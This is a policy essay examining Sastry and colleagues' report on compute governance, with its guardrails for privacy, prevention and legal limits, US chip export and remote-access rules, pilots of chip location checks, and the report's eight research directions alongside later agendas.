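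Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's output of the most advanced processors, the 3- to 5-nanometre generations, in 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2022 estimate of about 1%, which counts chips and includes the 7-nanometre generation. Epoch AI measures production in wafers, the discs of silicon from which factories cut chips. One AI chip takes as much silicon as several phone chips, so AI's share of wafers is larger than its share of chips.

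The same four companies used over 90% of high-bandwidth memory, by value, and over 90% of advanced packaging capacity. So a government that wanted to spare other industries would do better to control memory and packaging than processors.

The distinction between AI chips and consumer chips may become less clear. The authors see no technical reason why AI must run on data-centre chips. A developer might link many gaming cards together, and a determined one might accept the loss of speed, especially if controls had put better chips out of reach. If that became practical, they write, governments might have to rely more on tools other than compute governance.

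Jeremy Howard, one of the critics the report cites, had argued seven months earlier that effective control of computing power would require surveillance of personal computers, which he considers unacceptable. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he wrote that gamers' machines held more computing capacity than those used for AI. Volunteers could pool their graphics cards over the internet to train a model, as they had pooled computers for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins.

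Sastry and colleagues prefer controls that some people can evade to surveillance of everyone. This is a large concession, because it gives up on controlling any AI capability that people can reach with gaming cards. So far the evidence favours them, since the largest published distributed training run used only about one-fortieth of GPT-4's estimated compute. But if distributed training matures, regulators will again face Howard's dilemma between leaky controls and mass surveillance.

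The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is consistent with this guardrail. Renting about 758 H100s, the rule's limit, would cost about $37 million a year at the report's price, far more than a consumer or a typical university laboratory could afford. Some treaty proposals are not consistent with it. The strictest of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would apply from 16 chips, which a university department could rent for between $250,000 and $785,000 a year at the two prices used earlier.

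*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses a possible international halt to dangerous AI development, helps explain why treaty designers propose such low compute thresholds. It favours monitoring only as much compute as is needed to avoid the risks, but recognises that this amount may grow as dangerous work comes to need fewer chips. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that the spread of capable small models makes regulating compute more important. It looks for ways to oversee platforms that pool scattered chips without compromising their users' privacy, and asks whether clients would share their names but not their purposes, or the reverse.

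### A check that reveals one bit

The second guardrail is to collect as little information as possible. For cloud computing, this means checking the identity only of customers who directly buy very large amounts of computing power, and using information that providers already have, such as chip-hours, chip types and how the chips are connected. A regulator would violate this guardrail by demanding a customer's code or training data when chip-hours were enough.

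Sastry and colleagues hope that technology can reduce the information much further, to "perhaps just a single bit", meaning a yes or a no. If a rule forbade unlicensed training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the chips could keep a signed log of the operations they performed. A program that both sides had examined would add them up, compare the total with the limit, and report to the regulator only whether the run complied. The regulator would not learn the total, the model's design or the data.

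Yes-or-no answers protect a company's secret only if the regulator cannot keep changing the question. Ten questions that each halve the remaining range would narrow it about a thousandfold, so the regulator could estimate the company's training compute quite closely. The law would therefore have to fix the question in advance. The company would also need to trust that the program sends nothing but the answer, and the regulator would need to trust that nobody has altered the log.

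States have a similar problem with weapons inspections. The report mentions a proposal for North Korea based on cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to an encrypted declaration and reveals it in steps, so inspectors can check each part without receiving everything at the start.

The location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act come close to this standard. A signal's delay shows that a chip is within a certain distance of a server, but not what work the chip is doing. However, the version that congressional leaders agreed to add to the defence bill also allows inventory monitoring, which could show the monitor how many chips a customer has.

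*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to any on-chip mechanism that examines computations for malicious use. It argues that such a mechanism would be at least a "government-mandated security vulnerability" in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all computing on those chips. It also argues that the mechanism could drive AI use into an underground market. The paper still accepts that compute governance can serve some domestic purposes.

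A one-bit check would address the objection about surveillance if it worked as designed, but the security objection would remain because any new mechanism gives attackers another target.

Sastry and colleagues propose research into which kinds of hardware, software and institutions could ease the trade-off between security and privacy, and they call for more pilot projects and public debate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda published two months later, also lists privacy and concentration of power among the risks that further work on compute governance must manage. The problem remains open, partly because many of the privacy-preserving tools are not ready and partly because engineers cannot settle how much a state should be allowed to know.

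### Prevention, review and legal limits

Compute controls act long before any harm occurs, so they also stop harmless work. Sastry and colleagues would therefore reserve them for harms that penalties cannot deal with afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. A company worth $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1% of it, so the threat of lawsuits would give it far too little reason to be careful. This guardrail would rule out restricting compute to prevent ordinary harms such as biased hiring.

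The paper does not specify how large a harm must be to qualify. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also leaves open whether a regime should cover only extinction or also events that would kill billions or millions of people. Without a definition, officials can stretch the category. The November 2026 rule seems to pass because it has a national-security purpose, but it would also cover a Chinese-owned company that rented 1,000 H100s for cancer research.

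Howard rejects any advance control of AI development because a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it. He would instead regulate risky applications and protect sensitive infrastructure, including DNA printers if AI made them dangerous. He accepts safety checks before anyone connects AI to certain infrastructure, so the two sides disagree mainly about where to apply prevention. The report argues that harm could begin inside a company before a model is released.

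The fourth guardrail is to review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. Controls can become too loose when a new technology falls outside them, or too strict when buyers can freely get the same product elsewhere. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a threshold equal to the largest run today would be a fifth of the largest run after one year and a twenty-fifth after two.

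The EU's unchanged threshold does not by itself prove neglect, since a review could conclude that the number should stay. The AI Diffusion Rule is a clearer failure because it remained in the regulations for eighteen months after the government announced it would not enforce the rule.

Regularly reviewing the threshold can conflict with the promise to leave small users alone. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a regulator would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to 10²³ within three years to keep covering the same ability. The rule would then reach the many university laboratories that can afford a run of that size. Sastry and colleagues would stop lowering the threshold before that point and use the time to build defences, so their annual review should sometimes end with a regulator giving up control.

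Their last guardrail is legal. A law should limit the kinds of controls a regulator can impose, the information it can demand and the organisations it can regulate. It should also provide for:

- public comment on proposed rules
- review by the courts
- protection for whistleblowers
- inspectors and consumer advocates inside the regulator
- advisory boards and public reports

The authors want these protections in statute where possible. This would rule out open-ended powers that an agency could widen by itself.

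The November 2026 rule falls short of the proposed guardrails. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments, and Congress had not passed the bill that would license remote access directly. The usual defence of issuing a rule this way is speed. The Chip Security Act, for example, was introduced in May 2025 and was still not law in early December 2026. The report itself says that safeguards must leave room to respond to fast technical change.

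### Who would gain from the rules

Critics also question whether governments can cooperate on such controls. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, puts more hope in continuous communication among countries, developers and professional bodies. R Street, the American think tank that published his study, says a worldwide AI regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will stop developing AI while its rivals continue. Treaties could still help with some malicious uses. Sastry and colleagues cite his study when they warn that international technology regulation has a mixed record. They answer in part that better verification would make agreements easier to reach, but most of the techniques it depends on are still immature.

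The objection about large companies is harder to answer. Howard was attacking *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed standards and possible licences for frontier developers. He pointed out that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI or Google. The white paper's first author, Markus Anderljung, is also a lead author of "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence".

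Howard argued that safety rules could themselves create a dangerous imbalance of power. Newcomers would need permission to compete with established companies, he argued, and the licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. He also thought that people inside a few companies would have the full models while everyone else had a restricted service, so anyone who wanted power would try to steal the models or get a job at one of those companies.

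This criticism applies more to licences and vetoes over training than to reporting. Sastry and colleagues cite Howard on the dangers of centralisation and list regulatory capture, in which companies bend a regulator to their own interests, among the risks. In the University of Cambridge press release, their co-author Diane Coyle argued that monitoring hardware would help competition authorities limit the power of the biggest technology companies and make room for new ones. Her argument is plausible for a chip registry, which would show how much capacity each company holds, but it does not apply to a licensing board that those companies influence.

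Exemptions for small companies, such as the revenue-based one in California's SB 53, help with part of the problem because start-ups do not bear the same costs as OpenAI. But a regulator will have to learn much of what it needs to know about frontier training from the companies it regulates. The advisory boards and consumer advocates the report lists would offset this only if they knew enough to challenge what the companies told them.

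## The report's eight research directions

Independent research can make regulators less dependent on the companies they regulate. Sastry and colleagues end their report with an appendix of eight research directions, in no stated order of priority. The appendix doesn't say what would settle the questions it raises, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Direction | The question in plain words | What would count as an answer |
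| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute efficiency | If an ability needs less compute every year, can controls do more than delay its spread, and how should society use the delay? | A reliable rate of decline, and cases where a defence arrived in time |
| Verification | Can one government check another's claims about compute without learning its secrets? | A method that rivals accept and that catches deliberate violations |
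| Regulatory flight | Which rules push computing to places with weaker ones? | Measurements of how much computing moves after a rule takes effect |
| Countries caught in competition | Can other countries stay out of the great powers' rivalry over chips? | A comparison of what countries did under pressure and how trade changed |
| Responsible compute provision | Should governments rely on regulation, liability or voluntary practice to make cloud providers careful? | Evidence of which approach stops more misuse, and at what cost |
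| Limits of scaling | What will stop training runs from growing, and when? | A forecast of costs and returns that later runs bear out |
| Piloting | Do the proposed mechanisms work outside a paper? | Trials with published results, including failures |
| Security and privacy | How much privacy must people give up for more security? | Tools whose effect on both outsiders can measure |

Some of these questions now have partial answers. For example, estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency exist but vary widely. Researchers have written much less about the countries caught in the middle, the incentives of cloud providers and the results of pilots, although governments and companies have acted on all three since 2024.

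### Countries caught in competition

Sastry and colleagues asked whether other countries could stay out of the conflict between the great powers or would have to ally with one side, and how this would affect chip supply chains.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given most of the world a strong reason to side with the United States. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the Allied Powers' rationing system in the First World War. A small American-led group would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes would have had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would each have faced a national cap.

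A company from one of these middle countries that the US Commerce Department certified could have obtained more than six times its country's cap. To be certified, the company had to reassess its business with embargoed countries. Poland was not in the favoured group, although it is a US ally through NATO.

The United States never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how the middle countries would have responded to the caps. The November 2026 rule on remote access abolished the groups. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that data centres in allied countries can still buy American chips, but sales now depend on who rents the computing power. The choice between the two powers has therefore shifted partly from governments to companies, which may have to give up either their largest Chinese customers or their supply of new chips.

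Before that, several countries in Southeast Asia had benefited from serving both sides. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly into the top ten importers of advanced American chips as the controls on China tightened. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Some of it served ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Another guest said the Malaysian company YTL Power had announced projects on neighbouring sites with Nvidia and the Chinese data centre operator GDS.

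Serving both sides was possible because the American rules were unclear. The October 2023 rule banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but did not say whether the ban covered renting computing to such an entity. The Bureau of Industry and Security now maintains that it did, which would mean that operators who rented to Chinese companies had been breaking the rule since 2023. This gives host countries a reason not to build an industry on a gap in another country's regulations.

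Buying Chinese chips does not avoid the problem either. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Malaysia has started to move towards the American position by planning to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* describes one reason why Washington might press for this. In late November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it shipped to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier. Import records alone would not have caught this, since the servers did arrive in Malaysia, and officials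 would have needed to check later that they were still there.

For countries that import chips, the provisional answer to the report's question is that they could avoid taking sides while the rules were loose, but this is getting harder. Most of the evidence comes from American lawyers and analysts, who write much more about what companies did than about what governments in the region wanted.

### Incentives for cloud providers

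Sastry and colleagues suggested three ways to make cloud providers more careful: governments could impose rules, courts could hold providers partly liable for lax efforts to stop misuse, or the industry could adopt good practices voluntarily.

Heim and colleagues considered voluntary practice and regulation in *Governing Through the Cloud*. A cloud provider can already write conditions on AI development into its terms of service and cut off customers who break them. But the authors doubted that voluntary norms would last. A company can change its own rules when circumstances change. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies should be a "Digital Switzerland" that took no government's side in a cyberattack, yet in 2022 it helped defend Ukrainian government networks.

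They also worry about providers with a stake in their customers. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic gave each side a reason to want fast progress, and therefore "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The report suggests whistleblower protection, spot checks, antitrust limits on such partnerships, and provider licences like those that water and energy companies need. A government could also make access to the newest chips conditional on good oversight, much as access to American banks depends on following rules against money laundering. Such a condition would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chipmaking.

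Liability has had less attention. Heim and colleagues discuss how providers' records could help assign responsibility after an accident, but making a provider pay for its own carelessness is a separate proposal. Suppose customer checks cost a provider $2 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a harmful misuse from 2% to 1%. If the provider had to pay for all the damage, the checks would save it money only if the expected damage from a misuse exceeded $200 million. If it had to pay a quarter, the threshold would be $800 million. Partial liability would therefore give the provider too little reason to prevent harms between those amounts.

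The American experience with Chinese customers gives some evidence of how much a government can achieve with advice. The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier told companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. In May 2025 it warned suppliers to treat a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of weapons or military-intelligence work, and threatened to blacklist some foreign companies that did such training. Eighteen months later it introduced a licence requirement, evidently because it thought the warning was not enough.

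Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, an exporter "knows" about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one. Katten adds that exporters who can't get information about a data centre's customers are presumed to know of a forbidden use. An operator who refuses to answer questions may therefore lose its supply of chips. This resembles liability in that it penalises companies for failing to ask. The rule also covers operators who train or supply models for a restricted company, so a provider can't avoid it by selling finished models instead of computing time.

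The legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate this kind of service. If a court agreed, the incentive for foreign operators could disappear until Congress acted.

Nvidia's new conditions for overseas cloud companies are a private alternative. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce them or what penalties customers could face. Its internal oversight is also open to question. On 23 November Nvidia said that a new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of the board, but a week later it said the officer would report to both the board and the chief executive. John Busenbark, a management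 professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters that the role was "almost certainly more ceremonial than substantive". Nvidia could enforce its conditions very effectively by refusing to sell chips, but it would lose revenue each time it did.

### What has been piloted

Sastry and colleagues thought that governments might need pilot studies before using some mechanisms widely. Their model was the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment showed that seismographs could detect nuclear tests, and it let both countries try the method before either had to rely on it.

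Chip location checks have had the largest trial so far, through Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia first showed the software privately, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The first version was for Blackwell chips, and Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that Nvidia was looking into support for older ones. The software was optional at first, but overseas AI cloud companies now have to use it.

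It isn't clear how much Nvidia can learn from its GPU monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, wrote that the software sends data to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform and that Nvidia could notice chips in forbidden regions. But TechCrunch, cited by Korea JoongAng Daily, reported that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Nvidia may have changed the design between the two reports, or one of them may be wrong.

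This deployment is large but not yet much of an experiment. These accounts don't report how often the software locates a chip correctly, how often it raises a false alarm, or whether anyone has tried to deceive it. A proper pilot could put chips in known places and pay a team to fake their locations. Money is probably not the obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers for checking locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. At the report's prices, leaving a 20,000-chip cluster idle for a day costs more than that.

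The other mechanisms have had smaller trials, or none:

| Mechanism | Who tried it | Scale | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location checks | Nvidia | More than 100,000 chips | No accuracy figures in the accounts above |
| Recognising chips by physical traits | Tee and Happel | Small tests | Up to 100% accuracy |
| Workload classifiers | Academic researchers | Ten model designs | 95% accuracy; evasion untested |
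| Attestation | Nvidia, as a commercial product | Single H100 chips | Useful to cloud customers; not yet available for large clusters |
| Licences for remote access | US government | Worldwide since November 2026 | Existing operators have until February 2027 |
| On-chip licences, compute caps and multiparty control | Nobody | None | No working prototype |

Analysts can also test some ideas on existing data. Ansari describes work by Ramli, who used customs records to look for hidden chip supply chains. One of the methods, a Granger causality test, checks whether past values of one series help to predict another. If a country's chip imports regularly predicted its later exports to China, investigators would have a reason to look at the companies involved. This could help answer the report's question about black-market chips in smaller countries, though it would miss chips that smugglers never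 declared.

Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive programs from the rest of a computer, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Ansari takes these attacks as a warning about relying on similar features in AI chips. A government that controls the chips would be at least as capable an attacker as these researchers.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part study for the British research funding agency ARIA, describes the most detailed security system meant to counter this threat and the obstacles to developing it. The design uses the separate processor in a tamper-proof case mentioned earlier. By Ansari's account, it would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip if someone broke in. The security designs would be open source so that outsiders could inspect them.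 The researchers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and think strong physical protection could take several years.

No two rival governments have tested a method on each other's chips, which is the most important difference between these trials and the Joint Verification Experiment. Even a modest joint test would be difficult, because China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned whether Nvidia's location checks could serve as a backdoor.

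### Later agendas

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), published five months after the report, contains a much longer list of research problems. It sorts them by what a regulator wants to do, such as verify or secure something, and by whether they concern data, compute, models or deployment. Heim, Anderljung and Bengio worked on both publications, and Hooker, the critic of compute thresholds, also worked on the later one.

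For compute, Reuel and colleagues turn the report's broad questions into engineering problems. One is how to define the chips that a rule should cover. Nvidia's A800 complied with the October 2022 export controls but could still do complex AI work, and it was a top seller in China until the US government revised the rules. Another is how much a developer loses by "slicing", which means using many weak chips instead of fewer powerful ones with the same total speed. They also ask how to recognise AI workloads when customers disguise them, and how to provide compute to people who lack it.

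Reuel and colleagues define the field in a way that excludes most of the report's questions about politics and law. Their problem areas omit countries caught in competition, provider incentives and regulatory flight. They acknowledge that technical tools can't settle such matters, and warn that hardware monitoring could also help someone spy on legitimate users.

*Governing Through the Cloud* keeps regulatory flight as a research topic and makes it easier to study. Heim and colleagues call for research on the elasticity of the compute market, meaning how much business moves when rules become stricter. Economists could measure this by comparing chip imports to the five countries covered by the November 2026 licence requirement with imports to similar countries outside the list.

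They also ask how to stop customers from splitting a run among providers, and argue that a well-placed threshold makes splitting harder. If the next generation of models needs ten times as much compute, a run of 10²⁷ operations would have to use more than ten providers to stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ at each. If every provider warned the regulator at half the threshold, the run would need more than twenty providers to avoid a warning. The argument is weaker when a leading model needs less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 probably did.

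Heim and Koessler concentrate on thresholds. They want research on "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If new methods let a developer reach with 10²⁶ operations what once took 3 × 10²⁶, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use, so they advise regulators against relying on effective compute yet. They also ask what information regulators need to enforce a threshold, and what to do about companies outside their jurisdiction. They suggest checking every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating, while Sastry and colleagues suggested checking at least once a year.

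Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether governments could slow the fall in compute requirements itself, for instance by restricting research on algorithms. This question is not in the report, and they want someone to estimate how much slowing the fall would help. The policy would be drastic because it would control ideas, which the report describes as much harder to govern than chips. They also call for better ways to find hidden sites, and for work on who would run a control regime and settle disputes between its members. They leave out privacy, and legal and commercial barriers.

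### Where the work has gone

Verification has drawn the most research, judging by what later papers cite. Koopmanschap and Barten's reference list contains ten works from 2024 and 2025 on verifying AI agreements or building controls into chips, but none devoted to providers' liability or to countries caught between the great powers. Their paper is about verification, so its reference list exaggerates the difference. But Ansari, who set out to review hardware governance in general, relies on many of the same works.

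The field is also small. Onni Aarne or James Petrie wrote or co-wrote five of the ten works, and Aarne also co-wrote Reuel and colleagues' agenda. Several of these papers assess designs by the same few people, so their agreement that a mechanism is promising is weaker evidence than the number of citations suggests.

Compute efficiency has probably received the next most attention. The report based its account on a 2023 paper by Pilz and colleagues, which Heim and Koessler also use to explain why thresholds need updating. Epoch AI and others have since published competing estimates of how fast efficiency is improving. Forecasters regularly study the limits of scaling, which matter to them for both commercial and policy reasons.

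The evidence on third countries and provider incentives comes mainly from journalists and from law firms explaining new rules to clients. These sources are good for learning what a rule requires but poor for judging whether it works. A law firm, for example, has little reason to follow data centres for a year to see whether their customer checks found anyone.
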